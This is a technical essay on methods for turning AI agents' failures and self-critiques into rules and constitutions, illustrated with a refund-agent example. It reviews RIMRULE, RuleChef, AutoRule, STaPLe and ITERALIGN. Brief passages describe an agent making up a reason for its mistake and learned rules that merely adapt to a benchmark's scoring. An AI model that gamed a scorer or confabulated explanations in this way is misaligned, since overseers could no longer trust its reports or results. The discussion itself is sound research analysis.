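Bharadwaj and colleagues offer a direct comparison between reflections in free text and reflections from code. In their "neural" version, a language model reviews the agent's progress every ten steps and writes down lessons. In the "symbolic" version, a program compares the agent's latest observation with regular expressions, which are templates for pieces of text, and inserts a prepared hint. For the task of looking at a bowl under a desk lamp, the templates detect whether the agent has seen the bowl, picked it up and seen the lamp. The mixed version shows the language model some of the program's hints as examples and then lets it write its own. These are the success rates with GPT-4:

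| Environment | No reflection | Neural | Symbolic | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlfWorld (household tasks) | 54.2% | 94.8% | 100% | 96.3% |
| BabyAI (finding objects in a grid of rooms) | 31.2% | 72.3% | 60.7% | 68.8% |
| PDDL (planning puzzles) | 76.7% | 78.3% | 85.0% | 80.0% |

Household tasks follow a predictable sequence of steps, which templates can track. BabyAI places objects and doors randomly, so less of the sequence can be written down in advance. The neural version performed best there with all three models that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested. Results elsewhere were less uniform, and with Gemini 2.0 the symbolic version was the weakest of the three approaches on AlfWorld. The symbolic version needs no extra language model calls for its reflections.

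People designed the symbolic patterns, which is a large confound in the comparison. Bharadwaj and colleagues extended templates from an earlier benchmark and wrote further rules after studying successful and failed runs. They also gave the symbolic agent hand-written instructions, including a worked example of mixing a two-ingredient cocktail for the bartending puzzles. The 100% result on AlfWorld therefore reflects human knowledge of the tasks as well as the form of the rules. It doesn't show that a model's self-critiques would work better as code.

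In Kovács, Verdha and Recski (2026), *RuleChef*, the language model writes the patterns itself, and a program decides which ones to keep. The model learns from labeled examples and feedback, not from critiques of its own failures, but the same loop could take a critique as its starting point:

1. The model reads a description of the task and some labeled examples, and writes a set of regular expressions.
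2. A program rejects any pattern that does not run or that matches almost any text.
3. The program runs the remaining patterns on the examples, groups the errors by type (missed, spurious or mislabeled) and shows the model a sample.
4. The model edits, adds or deletes patterns.
5. The program tests the new set on held-out examples, which the model has not seen. It keeps the change only if the overall score does not fall or the precision, meaning the share of matches that are correct, goes up.

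After the last round, the patterns run without the language model. The main test was finding personal information in judgments of the European Court of Human Rights. One learned pattern, `(?:no\.?\s*)(\d{4,6}/\d{2,4})`, finds case numbers such as "no. 6210/73". Programmers can read this pattern, but the people at a court or a shop who know the subject best often cannot.

Step 5 matters a lot. The table shows F1 scores, which range from 0 to 100 and combine precision with the share of items found.

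| Procedure | Dates, quantities and codes | Names, places and other items |
|---|---|---|
| Model writes the patterns once | 74.2 | 7.4 |
| Model also repairs them, without the held-out test | 63.2 | 38.2 |
| Model repairs them and must pass the held-out test | 83.5 | 44.4 |

Without the test, repairs made the patterns for dates and codes worse because the model fitted them too closely to the errors it had just seen. These results come from single runs, but the differences are much larger than the variation of about three points between repeated runs. The learned patterns did better on items with a fixed format than the same language model did when asked to find the items directly. They did worse on names and places because a template cannot distinguish a person's name from other capitalized words. The patterns took 0.6 milliseconds per document, compared with about 1,500 for the language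 model.

Kovács and colleagues also tried editing rules through written feedback, the part of their work closest to a self-critique. One pattern for quantities kept matching case numbers such as 1432/03. A person wrote one sentence telling the model never to match numbers of that form, and after one round of repair the F1 score for quantities rose from 5.7 to 35.6. Similar sentences about two other patterns brought gains of 3.4 and 0.6 points. The score for dates, which received no feedback, stayed the same. The score for demographic details fell by 2.7 points, which may be chance.

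The automatic test had missed the fault in the quantity pattern because the pattern matched only two items in the held-out examples, both correctly, which gave it 100% precision. A person found the fault by reading the rule. Tests reveal only the errors that their examples contain, so the shop would have the same problem if none of its test orders came from a customer with two recent purchases.

A model can also write the feedback. In one version, a model critiques the patterns, and the repair step receives its comments as it would a person's. After three rounds, the scores were slightly lower for dates and codes (80.9) and clearly lower for names and places (35.9). After eight rounds, they were 81.7 and 47.8, with only nine patterns left. That version also merges and removes rules, so the effect of the critic alone is unknown.

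Patterns do not have to cover every case. In one set of customer questions to a bank, 126 learned rules covered 62.5% and answered 97.6% of those correctly. The remaining questions could go to a language model, which was right 98% of the time. A shop could similarly use code for refunds that depend only on dates and amounts, and the agent for the rest.

### Blocking the action

A function like `may_refund` prevents a bad refund only if the harness calls it before the payment. Wu and colleagues added a check of this kind to their household agent. In each state s, there is a set C(s) of permitted actions, and the harness carries out the proposed action a only if

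a ∈ C(s)

Otherwise the model has to propose something else, or the agent uses a safe default. With the check, success on the 74 test tasks rose from 87.8% to 91.4%, a gain of between two and three tasks.

This gain provides little evidence about rules from self-critiques. The permitted actions come from the environment or the user, and in the published algorithm, the check receives the proposed action and the current state but not the memory of rules that the agent derived from its failures. So the experiment supports blocking invalid actions, but it does not show what would happen if the agent's own rules could block them.

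Enforcing self-derived rules with hard checks is risky because a hard check applies a false rule as strictly as a true one. Suppose the model only guessed the 30-day refund limit and the shop allows 60 days. If the false limit were in the agent's prompt, the agent might still notice the correct one on the shop's returns page and ask a colleague. If it were in the payment code, the shop would refuse every valid refund between day 31 and day 60, however well the agent reasoned. Wu and colleagues recommend that a person approve any rule before it becomes a hard constraint in a high-stakes setting.

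For the refund agent, the date limit is a good candidate for a hard check once the manager has confirmed the number. The order database contains everything the check needs, and a wrong payment is difficult to recover. The instructions for explaining a refusal politely can stay as text, since no program could verify that the agent follows them.

The date limit should also stay in the prompt, or the agent may promise a customer a refund that the check then blocks. The shop then has two copies of the rule and has to change both when it extends the return period to 60 days at Christmas. If the prompt still has the 30-day limit, the agent will turn away eligible customers before the check runs.

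## Extracting if-then rules from failures and shortening the list

The manager wrote the shop's first rule by hand after reading one trace. Suppose that six months later the shop has flagged 100 mistakes. Writing a rule for each would take a long time, and many of the rules would be nearly identical. RIMRULE automates the work by having a language model draft rules from failed traces and then using a search procedure to shorten the list, based on a criterion from information theory.

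### From a failed trace to a rule

Gao and Yao tested RIMRULE on agents that answer questions by calling tools. Their main example comes from ToolHop, a benchmark whose questions take several tool calls. The question is how many letters, leaving out the first and last, are in the first name of the maternal grandfather of Viacheslav I of Kiev. (He was Harold Godwinson, the English king who died at Hastings, so the answer is four.) The agent asked a tool for the maternal grandfather directly, and the tool returned "no data found". From there the procedure runs as follows:

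1. **Compare the traces.** A language model receives the question, the tool descriptions, the failed trace and a correct trace for the same question. A correct trace looks up the mother first and then her father.
2. **Find the root error.** The model ignores errors that merely follow from an earlier one. It labels the root error as a bad breakdown into steps, a wrong tool or a wrong input to a tool. Here the breakdown was bad.
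3. **Strip the case details.** The model writes an if-then rule without names or values from the case. If a question involves a specific family relationship, the agent should first identify the relatives in between.
4. **Test the rule on its own case.** The agent tries the question again with the rule in its prompt, and the rule survives only if the result improves. After a partial improvement, the model drafts further rules.
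5. **Translate it into five fixed fields.** A model fills the fields from a closed vocabulary, which it has built from the whole batch of rules.
6. **Consolidate.** The search procedure deletes or broadens rules.
7. **Retrieve.** For a new question, the harness selects the rules whose fields match best, which worked better than matching on text, and adds them to the prompt as ordinary sentences.

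Step 4 would probably have caught the refund agent's false critique, because a rule to check the purchase date would not have changed the outcome. Passing a single rerun is weaker evidence, because an agent could succeed on its second attempt even if the rule is useless. In *ContraPrompt*, Rishav, Pujari and Rastogi (2026) found that 20% to 37% of failed first attempts succeeded on a retry, with feedback that was often just a request to think more carefully.

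In the prompt for step 5, Gao and Yao give a sample record for the domain of family relationships. Its qualifier is that the task has several steps in order, and its action is to break the question down and validate the result. The last two fields mark the rule as mandatory and the tool category as data processing.

Records like this leave out much of a rule's advice. One of Gao and Yao's published sample rules is to use a general web search instead of a news tool. Another is to use a search tool instead of a booking tool when the user is only looking at options. These two rules and two others with different advice all have the same record, so a program that reads only the records cannot distinguish the four. A rule about checking that a tool's name exists has the domain "TRANSPORTATION", presumably left over from the case that produced it. The agent still gets the full advice because the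 prompt contains the rules' full sentences.

### Minimum description length

The draft rules overlap, and some apply only to the case that produced them. To choose among them, Gao and Yao use minimum description length, a principle Jorma Rissanen introduced in 1978. Under this principle, the best theory of some data gives the shortest total description, counting both the theory and whatever it leaves unexplained.

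Copying out a list of 1,000 past refund decisions takes 1,000 entries, but "refund within 30 days, except in these 12 cases" takes one sentence and 12 entries. NYU's *Minimum Description Length Learning* explains that a general rule saves space because it removes the need to specify each instance. A longer rule could cover the 12 exceptions too, but it is worth having only if the extra clauses are shorter than the 12 entries.

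RIMRULE's version adds a cost for the rules to a cost for the data:

total cost = α × (total length of the rules) − [k ln(k/n) + (n − k) ln(1 − k/n)]

Here n is the number of failures in the training set, and k is the number that the agent gets right once it has the rules. A rule's length is the number of tokens in its symbolic form, so wordy phrasing does not increase it. α is the penalty per token. Penalties are measured in nats, the unit of information based on natural logarithms (one nat is about 1.44 bits).

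The search starts with all the draft rules. Each edit either deletes a rule or broadens a rule about one tool to cover a category of tools. The search accepts an edit if it lowers the total cost, and stops when no single edit would lower it further.

Suppose the shop's rules correct 80 of its 100 failures. One of them has ten tokens at 0.3 nats each, so deleting it saves 3 nats. Without it, the agent corrects only 75 failures. The data cost changes as follows:

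- with the rule: −(80 ln 0.80 + 20 ln 0.20) ≈ 50.0
- without the rule: −(75 ln 0.75 + 25 ln 0.25) ≈ 56.2

Deletion saves 3 nats and adds about 6.2, so the rule stays.

### Why the formula can delete useful rules

Now suppose that the rules correct only 30 failures, and that deleting the same rule lowers this to 25:

- with the rule: −(30 ln 0.30 + 70 ln 0.70) ≈ 61.1
- without the rule: −(25 ln 0.25 + 75 ln 0.75) ≈ 56.2

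This time the data term falls by about 4.9 nats. The shorter list saves another 3 nats, so deletion lowers the total by about 7.9 nats, and the search deletes a rule that was correcting five failures.

The data cost is the length of a message that records which failures the rules corrected, for a reader who already knows the overall share. Such a message is short when nearly all the entries are the same, and it makes no difference whether they are all "corrected" or all "not corrected". The cost is therefore symmetric around one half:

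| Failures corrected (of 100) | Data cost (nats) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 25 | 56.2 |
| 50 | 69.3 |
| 75 | 56.2 |
| 100 | 0 |

If p is the share of failures corrected, losing one correction changes the description length of the data by about ln(p / (1 − p)), which is +1.4 nats at 80%, zero at 50% and −0.8 at 30%. When p is below 50%, lowering α does not prevent rules from being deleted, because the data's description length alone favors deletion.

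The textbook use of the principle for decision trees differs in that only a tree's errors need further description. In Patterson's (2001) lecture notes, *Minimum Description Length Principle*, a tree that classifies every example correctly needs no further description, and any other tree needs only a list of its exceptions. RIMRULE could do something similar by fixing the expected share of corrected failures in advance. If that share were 90%, each lost correction would add ln 9 ≈ 2.2 nats to the description length, whether the rules currently correct 80 failures or 30.

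*SCAFFOLD* (2026), which manages a library of reusable skills for web agents, avoids the symmetry in another way. Its data cost is the length of past successful runs rewritten using the stored skills, so deleting a skill either leaves the data cost unchanged or raises it.

The data term has long caused problems in rule learning. Quinlan (1994), in *The Minimum Description Length Principle and Categorical Theories*, reported that a common way of applying the principle to theories without probabilities could select theories that predict poorly. A new encoding in *MDL and Categorical Theories (Continued)* (Quinlan, 1995) improved accuracy slightly across 25 datasets. *Learning Logical Rules using Minimum Message Length* (2025) reported that a learner using a different length-based criterion clearly outperformed learners based on minimum description length and was hardly affected by the balance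 of positive and negative examples.

### Did the reported runs start from a strong rule set?

Gao and Yao acknowledge that correcting no failures would minimize the data cost. They say this never happens in practice because the search starts from a high-performing rule set, where deleting a useful rule sharply raises the data cost. Under their formula, this requires the starting rules to correct more than half of the training failures, but they do not report what share the rules correct.

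The paper's other figures allow a rough estimate. The agent, running on the small model Llama 3.2, got about 73% of the ToolHop test questions wrong. If it did about as badly on the 392 training questions, it failed about 290 of them. Those failures produced only 72 rules, so at most a quarter of the failures yielded a rule of their own. To correct more than half of the failures, the rules would also have to fix about 70 that they did not come from. That seems unlikely, since all 72 rules together raised accuracy on new questions of the same kind by only 1.1 percentage points. For the other main benchmark, BFCL (the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard), the same reasoning gives 151 rules for about 370 failures, or 41%.

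However, the search removed only 5 of the 72 rules and 30 of the 151. If it had started with fewer than half of the failures corrected, deleting useful rules would have lowered both parts of the objective it was minimizing, and it should have continued until almost no useful rules were left. Perhaps the rules corrected many more training failures than the estimate suggests, or perhaps the search counted only the failures that had yielded a rule, in which case it started with close to 100% corrected.

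Either way, the shop should calculate its own k/n before using the formula. If k/n is below one half, the formula needs a different data cost.

### Costs the objective leaves out

Even with a strong start, the objective counts failures but ignores how serious they are. If the shop's rules correct 80 of 100 failures, a rule that corrects only one is worth 1.4 nats, less than the 3 saved by deleting it. The rule about matching order numbers could disappear this way if order 4471 was the only such case, however expensive the next one might be. *SkillZip* (2026), a method for shortening agents' written skills, prevents this with a hard constraint against deleting unique rules.

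The objective also omits harm to tasks that the agent already gets right, because its data consist only of failures. Ren, Liu and Tan (2026), in *Robust Failure, Conservative Repair*, derive the condition under which a rule raises accuracy overall:

π > r / (f + r)

π is the share of cases where the rule applies that the agent got wrong before the rule was added. The rule corrects a share f of those wrong answers and spoils a share r of the right ones. Suppose a refund rule corrects 60% of wrong decisions and spoils 10% of right ones. It helps only if the agent previously got more than one in seven of the applicable cases wrong. If the agent was handling 95% of refunds correctly and the rule applies to every refund, then in 1,000 refunds it corrects 30 decisions and spoils 95. RIMRULE's data cost would count only the 30 corrections.

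The objective also doesn't account for contradictions between rules. For example, one published ToolHop rule is to find a grandparent by querying each family link in turn, but another is to resolve the relationship directly with a genealogy tool, without looking up unrelated relatives.

### What the rules achieved

Gao and Yao used two test sets for each benchmark, a random sample of questions and a set whose tools never appeared in training. These are the results for Llama 3.2:

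| | ToolHop, random sample | ToolHop, unseen tools | BFCL, random sample | BFCL, unseen tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rules | 26.5% | 35.1% | 50.1% | 45.0% |
| All drafts (72 and 151 rules) | 27.6% | 42.1% | 54.8% | 47.6% |
| After consolidation (67 and 121 rules) | 31.1% | 43.1% | 56.6% | 48.5% |

The improvement on unseen tools is the most encouraging result, because rules that only recorded the quirks of particular tools would not have helped there. On the random ToolHop sample, most of the gain came from consolidation. This is surprising because consolidation removed only five rules, but the search could also broaden the rules it kept. The sample has only 70 questions, so the 3.5 points amount to two or three questions.

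The alternative is to ask a language model to merge similar rules. With merging by prompt, accuracy on the random samples was 27.5% on ToolHop and 52.1% on BFCL, compared with 31.1% and 56.6% for consolidation by description length. The unshortened lists had scored 27.6% and 54.8%, so merging by prompt brought no benefit on ToolHop and did some harm on BFCL. A model that sees only the text of the rules has no way to know which of them correct failures. (Some methods for distilling a constitution instead group similar principles and keep one from each group.)

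The better method needs many more runs. ToolHop's list has 72 rules, with two possible edits per rule, and there are about 290 failures. If the search tests every edit on every failure, a single pass over the list takes up to about 40,000 attempts. The shop would have to run such attempts in its test copy of the order system.

A smaller experiment is closer to what a shop could manage. RIMRULE learned only four rules from 90 training tasks in another part of BFCL. Accuracy rose from 55.2% to 62.1% on the random sample and from 46.0% to 60.0% on unseen tools. One rule is not to swap the source and target currencies when converting an amount. A manager could check a list of that length in a few minutes.

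Correct traces are also useful for fine-tuning, or training the model's weights. Fine-tuning alone beat rules alone on three of the four test sets in the table, often by a wide margin (43.8% against 31.1% on the random ToolHop sample). The exception was ToolHop with unseen tools, where rules reached 43.1% and fine-tuning 38.5%. The fine-tuned model gained another 3.6 to 6.6 points when rules were added, and a version of GPT-4o that its developer had trained to call functions gained 2.1 to 2.6, so the rules corrected some errors that remained after training. All these models are now old, and stronger ones may make fewer of these errors.

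### Using one model's rules with another

A written rule can move to another model without any training. Gao and Yao learned one set of rules from Llama 3.2's failures and another from GPT-4o's, then gave both sets to four models. The table shows accuracy on the random ToolHop sample:

| Model using the rules | No rules | Llama 3.2's rules | GPT-4o's rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 26.5% | 31.1% | 31.3% |
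| GPT-4o | 58.1% | 57.4% | 60.3% |
| Llama 4 | 73.8% | 76.7% | 77.4% |
| o1-mini | 53.2% | 57.4% | 56.1% |

Every combination improved on BFCL, by 1.7 to 6.5 points. The only decline was on ToolHop, where GPT-4o with the weaker model's rules dropped 0.7 points, which could easily be chance.

Ren and colleagues found that rules transferred less well between models. They extended a "cheat sheet" of advice for reasoning puzzles with rules drawn from one model's failures, and all four models from other families then did worse than with the original sheet, by 1.0 to 3.7 points. The tasks may explain the difference. Rules for tool use partly describe the tools, which are the same for every model, whereas a rule for a puzzle may correct one model's reasoning habit but cause errors in a model without that habit.

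Their revised method drafts rules only from failures that at least one of two other models shares. Failures unique to the source model serve as examples of when *not* to apply the rule. Each draft must then pass a test on separate questions that penalizes making right answers wrong. If no draft passes, the cheat sheet stays unchanged. On 295 fresh questions, the rules that passed applied to 16, corrected four answers and made none wrong. The gain is small for about 25,000 paid model calls, though they cost only about $20.

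The same rules were less safe with other models. On a separate set of 400 questions, they corrected three of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's answers and made five correct answers wrong. *Distilling Reasoning Traces into Advisory Prompts for Software Engineering Tasks* (2026) also found that shared failures only weakly predict whether one model's rules will help another. The shop should therefore test its rules again if it changes the model behind its agent.

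### Rules as a training reward

In *AutoRule*, Wang and Xiong (2025) extract rules from a model's reasoning about other models' answers. They show the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 two answers to a question, reveal which one won a preference comparison, and ask why. A second prompt extracts rule-like statements from the reasoning text, and a third merges the statements from all the comparisons, typically leaving 1% to 2% of them. In one dataset, 256 comparisons produced 25 rules, such as checking answers against the context provided and balancing thoroughness with brevity.

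DeepSeek-R1 is given the winner before it explains the choice, so it may make up a reason, as the refund agent did. Wang and Xiong therefore checked the rules on new comparisons. When only one answer satisfied a rule, it was the preferred answer in 67% to 86% of cases, depending on the rule. Extracting rules from the reasoning text gave better results than extracting them from the final explanation.

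During training, a small model judges whether each answer satisfies each rule, and the share of rules satisfied becomes part of the reward. The rules never appear in the trained model's prompt. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of general helpfulness that corrects for answer length, the trained model won 21.6% of comparisons with GPT-4 Turbo, while the best model trained without the rules won 16.8%.

It is unclear how much of this gain comes from the extracted rules. The judge counted a rule as satisfied only if the answer was also concise, a condition that Wang and Xiong added by hand. Without that condition, the win rate was at most 16.5%, so the advantage disappeared. They did not test having the same judge reward conciseness alone, which would have shown whether the rules added anything.

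For the shop, the bigger difference from RIMRULE is that, although the 25 rules are easy to read, no record links a particular answer to any of them once training is over, and changing one means training again. Training took 15 hours on eight graphics processors in this experiment.

### Working without correct traces

RIMRULE needs a correct trace for every failure it learns from, and a free self-critique has none. That is why the refund agent had to guess the cause of its mistake. Gao and Yao suggest that where only a score is available, one could draft several rules and keep those that raise it, but they leave this to future work. (MetaReflection, an earlier method, builds general instructions from self-critiques of past failures.)

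Rishav and colleagues get correct traces from the agent itself. It tries each training question up to three times, and when a later attempt does better, a model compares the best and worst attempts and writes a rule. Without these pairs, scores fell by an average of 16% relative to the full method. They fell by the same amount when the model saw only the final answers, so the useful information came from the reasoning before the answer. But the agent also got feedback on its earlier attempts before trying again, which may explain part of the difference between the two traces. The method still needs an answer key to score the attempts, and some of its rules only adapt to the scoring, such as leaving out phrases like "The answer is" because the benchmark penalizes extra words.

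*Dual-Grained Agent Memory and Shapley Context Attribution for Multimodal Agentic Learner* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) also starts from repeated attempts and known final answers. A model turns the attempts into if-then rules and merges them by type of problem. To find out which rules help, the system reruns problems with different subsets of the rules and gives each rule its Shapley value, which is the average improvement from adding that rule, over all possible orders of adding the rules. If either of two near copies is enough to solve a problem, each gets a value of one half. RIMRULE's deletion test would instead drop one copy, because the other is enough. The Shapley values only affect which rules the system retrieves first, so they do not shorten the list.

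With Gemini 3 Flash, these rules alone raised accuracy from 86.2% to 88.4% on one set of problems with images and from 69.0% to 73.4% on another. On a third, accuracy fell from 82.4% to 82.1%. Combining the rules with worked examples did better on all three.

Repeated attempts suit questions with an answer key. For refunds, someone at the shop has to decide what the right outcome was before any attempt can be scored. That person can usually write the correct trace with little extra effort. For order 4471, the trace has three steps: open the order, see that the purchase was 53 days ago, and ask a colleague instead of paying.

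## Distilling a constitution from a model's self-corrections

A colleague confirms that order 4471 is too old for a refund, and the agent tells the customer, "Your request does not meet our refund criteria." The message is accurate and breaks no rule, but the shop's staff would have named the deadline, expressed some regret and perhaps mentioned the manufacturer's warranty. If-then rules don't fix this well, because no single step went wrong and there are many good ways to refuse. A constitution's general principles, such as giving the reason for a refusal, suit this kind of writing better.

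People wrote the 16 principles of Constitutional AI by hand. Ramji, Naseem and Fernandez Astudillo (2025), in *Latent Principle Discovery for Language Model Self-Improvement*, collect principles from a model's own corrections instead. They call their method STaPLe, for Self-Taught Principle Learning. (OmniReflect's stored lessons also go by the name of a constitution, but they are about completing tasks.)

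### From a first answer to a principle

STaPLe needs a large set of prompts that each come with a good reference answer. For the shop, these could be customers' messages and the replies that staff wrote. One round goes as follows:

1. **Answer.** The model answers the prompt. If the answer is already close to the reference, the procedure moves on to the next prompt.
2. **Take a hint.** The model sees its answer next to the reference and names a high-level principle that would bring the answer closer to it. It does this 16 times.
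3. **Critique.** For each candidate principle, the model criticizes its first answer on that point alone. It no longer sees the reference.
4. **Revise.** The model rewrites the answer using each critique, which gives 16 revisions.
5. **Select.** A program keeps the revision most similar to the reference, along with its principle. If no revision is closer to the reference than the first answer was, the program discards the prompt.
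6. **Cluster.** The program groups principles with similar meanings. This step and the next are optional.
7. **Replace.** Within each group, the most central principle takes the place of all the others.
8. **Fine-tune.** The model trains on the surviving examples, each of which contains the prompt, the first answer, the principle and the revision.
9. **Repeat.** The trained model starts again with new prompts.

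After training, the model no longer needs a reference. It writes an answer, names a principle and revises the answer, all in one reply.

Ramji and colleagues ran four rounds with three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. The prompts came from public datasets of conversations, general instructions, Reddit posts to summarize and questions about Wikipedia articles. The first round used 50,000 prompts and each later round used 10,000. A prompt that needs revising takes 49 model calls (one answer, then 16 principles, 16 critiques and 16 revisions), so the first round could take up to about 2.5 million calls.

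The mathematics behind the method treats the principle as a hidden variable, something unobserved that connects the first answer to the reference:

p(g | x, a) = Σ p(g | x, a, z, r) × p(r, z | x, a)

Here x is the prompt, a the first answer, g the reference, z a principle and r a revision. The sum runs over all possible principles and revisions. The first factor measures how well the revision matches the reference, and the second is the model's probability of writing that principle and revision. Computing the full sum is infeasible, so the method approximates it with the 16 samples. Training then makes the successful principles and revisions more probable.

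Under the formula, a principle z counts as good if the revision that follows it resembles the reference, whether or not z is why the first answer fell short.

### Measuring closeness to the reference

The standard version of STaPLe measures resemblance with Rouge-L, a score for overlapping words:

score = 2L / (m + n)

The two texts have m and n words, and L is the length of the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. An answer that scores above 0.4 is not revised.

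Suppose the staff's reply is "You cannot return the headphones after 30 days" and the agent's draft is "You can return the headphones after 30 days." The two share seven of eight words in order, so the draft scores 14/16, or 0.88, and passes without revision. A correct reply, "Sorry, the return period for this order has ended," scores only 2/17, or 0.12. Word overlap may be good enough to steer the style of thousands of answers, but the shop could not use it to check whether a reply states the right decision.

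Ramji and colleagues also tried using a language model, Phi-4, instead of Rouge-L to judge similarity. After three rounds with clustering, Llama scored 35.6% with Phi-4 and 35.7% with Rouge-L on AlpacaEval, the test of general helpfulness from the AutoRule experiments, so the gains on that test don't depend on measuring similarity by word overlap.

### How much the principles add

The table shows win rates on AlpacaEval. All the trained versions except the one in the second row went through four rounds.

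| Version of the model | Llama 3.1 8B | Granite 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 26.9% | 30.2% | 30.4% |
| Trained on reference answers | 26.4% | 30.1% | 30.0% |
| Trained on revisions, without principles | 31.8% | 35.6% | 37.8% |
| Trained on revisions and principles | 33.4% | 38.4% | 40.2% |
| The same, with clustering | 34.9% | 38.8% | 39.9% |

Most of the improvement comes from the revisions. Without clustering, Llama gained 6.5 points when trained with principles and 4.9 when trained without them. From the second round on, though, the two versions also train on different revisions, because different models write them. The first round is a cleaner comparison because both versions trained on the same 28,200 revisions. The version with principles scored 32.2% and the one without scored 29.1%, so stating a principle before revising does seem to help.

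The wording of the principle matters much less. When Ramji and colleagues replaced each principle with the central member of its cluster, Llama's first-round score was 31.9%, almost the same as with the original wording. They did not test irrelevant labels, which would have shown whether the principle's meaning matters at all or whether the model just benefits from writing something before it revises.

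More rounds do not always help. Llama's score reached 35.6% in the third round and fell to 33.4% in the fourth, when Granite's score also declined. The drop was smaller with clustering, which explains Llama's higher final score in the last row. In the third round, Llama's scores with and without clustering were nearly identical.

### What the constitutions contain

To group the principles, a program turns each one into an embedding, a list of numbers that is close to the lists for texts with similar meanings. It then merges the nearest groups until the remaining ones are farther apart than a chosen threshold. To represent each group, it keeps the medoid, the member with the smallest total distance to the others. This reduces thousands of principles to a few dozen.

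Llama's final constitution has 29 entries, including "Directness and Assertiveness", "Conciseness and Clarity", "Empathy and Emotional Validation", "Avoiding Assumptions" and "Redirect to a more acceptable alternative". Clarity and empathy account for most of the examples. Ramji and colleagues saw the same pattern in Granite's constitution and attributed it to the prompts, many of which ask for summaries or touch on sensitive subjects.

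A list this short lets a reader notice things they couldn't see in the weights. One of Llama's entries recommends "a plausible yet incomplete answer or an educated guess" when direct information is missing. A company might well remove this rule. It probably comes from the question-answering data, where the reference always contains an answer and so can overlap with a guess but not with an admission of ignorance.

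The lists also contain some overlapping or narrow entries. Llama's has three about leaving out unnecessary information or phrases. Twenty-two of Qwen's 49 entries contain the word "clarity" or "clarify". Granite's list includes "Recipe Variety", left over from a narrow group of prompts.

More importantly, hardly any entry includes a condition for when it applies. "Directness and Assertiveness", for example, does not specify which customers should get a direct answer. The constitution is a readable list of what the model may aim for, but the trained model chooses when to pursue each aim for each prompt, using a learned norm that remains implicit in its weights.

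By the fourth round, the constitutions had shrunk to about half their first-round size. Ramji and colleagues interpret this as the models settling on a stable set of principles. But the first round used five times as many prompts as each later round, and fewer prompts yield fewer principles, which would normally form fewer clusters. The researchers also set the thresholds by hand, checking that at least 30 clusters remained in each of the first three rounds. The shrinkage may still be partly real, because they lowered the threshold after the first round, which by itself would produce more clusters. A fair test would use the same number of prompts and the same threshold in every round.

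### What an auditor can trace

STaPLe's training examples look like a good audit trail because each one pairs a correction with a stated principle. Suppose the shop has trained its agent this way on staff replies, and the manager wants to know why the agent now mentions the date the return period ended.

STaPLe leaves critiques out of the training data, and the finished model names a principle and then writes the revision without a critique in between. A critique would connect the broad principle to a particular sentence. For the refusal to order 4471, it might have been that the customer cannot tell which deadline applied.

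Clustering also removes the link between a revised reply and the principle that guided the revision. Suppose the model proposed "Name the date on which the return period ended" and revised its reply accordingly. The clustering program puts this principle in a group whose medoid is "Clarity and Specificity", and that medoid becomes the label in the training example, while the revision stays the same. The manager who reads the record then finds a principle that had no part in producing the reply and doesn't mention dates.

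One variant replaces a principle only if the whole example remains about as probable under the model as before, and otherwise drops the example. This partial check removes the worst mismatches, but a label can plausibly fit a revision without having led to it. Llama finished at 33.7% with the check and 34.9% without it.

Even the original principle may have had little to do with the improvement. As with RIMRULE's reruns, a second attempt can succeed by luck, and here the program picks the best of 16. Suppose every principle were useless and each revision had a 5% chance of beating the first answer anyway. If the attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success would be

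1 − 0.95¹⁶ ≈ 56%

In the first round, Llama produced a usable revision for 28,200 of 50,000 prompts, which is also 56%. Although the match is a coincidence, it shows that the success of the selected revision is weak evidence for the principle attached to it, not that the principles were useless. The missing comparison is sixteen revisions of the same answer without any principle.

Two published examples show how much the labels vary in quality. Asked for a blog post of under 300 words, the trained Llama wrote one that was too long, chose the label "Conciseness and Clarity" and shortened the post. The label describes that correction well. Granite had to rewrite a statement about the European Central Bank in a serious tone, without alarmism, and include the words "ink" and "memoirs". Its first version lacked both words. It then chose the label "Urgency and Action Steps" and added both words,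 along with a sentence calling the matter one of "utmost urgency". An auditor relying on this label would miss the most useful change, the addition of the required words, and the label itself suggests the alarmism that the user wanted to avoid.

Ramji and colleagues acknowledge that a label does not capture all the reasoning behind a correction. They suggest that people review the constitution before each round of training and delete a principle by dropping all the training examples in its cluster. Ramji and colleagues report no test of this, and the clusters are imprecise. Dropping the cluster for educated guesses could remove some good answers, while other guesses might remain in the cluster for "Directness and Assertiveness". Once the model has trained on the examples, deleting a principle means training again from an earlier version.

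The shop could restore much of the audit trail with little effort by storing the original principle and its critique next to the cluster's label, even if the model never trains on them. Those records would show how each example came about. Tests of the trained agent's behavior would still be needed to check whether it acts on the principle it names.

### Letting a stronger model name the faults

STaPLe uses the same model to make the mistake and to name the principle. *ITERALIGN* (Chen, Wen and colleagues, 2024) divides the work between models. It tests a small model with red-team prompts, which are written to provoke harmful answers, and uses GPT-3.5 to pick out the bad responses. GPT-4 then writes principles to address what those responses have in common. The small model revises its answers under those principles and is trained on the revisions, and the process repeats with the next batch.

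The early principles were broad, such as protecting "the well-being and safety of all living beings". By the 78th batch, one was as specific as ensuring accuracy in mathematical calculations. Chen and colleagues expected this shift because training removes common faults first and leaves rarer ones.

The harmlessness score of Vicuna-7B, an early open model, rose from 79.3% to 93.1% (from 46 to 54 correct answers out of 58) on a test in which the model chooses between two answers. The larger Vicuna-13B gained only one correct answer. All the models are now several generations old.

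The method has no filter for principles that make no sense. One entry in a published constitution is mostly GPT-4's assessment that a particular message was neutral and contained no harmful language. GPT-4 produced this assessment because its prompt instructed it to judge the text and propose principles in the same reply. A format check or a person reading the list could easily have caught the entry.

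### Testing principles against people's choices

Many companies already have records of which of two answers people preferred. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, try to compress such records into a short constitution. Formally, they look for the list c that maximizes

agreement(original choices, choices of a model that follows c), with at most n principles in c

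A language model sees each pair of answers and which one won, then proposes principles that would explain the choice. A program clusters the proposals and picks one at random from each cluster. At this stage, the principles may be made-up reasons, as in AutoRule. A model then tests each remaining principle on every pair by deciding which answer the principle favors, or that it doesn't apply. The program ranks the principles by correct minus incorrect predictions, discards any that apply to less than 10% of the pairs, and keeps the best few.

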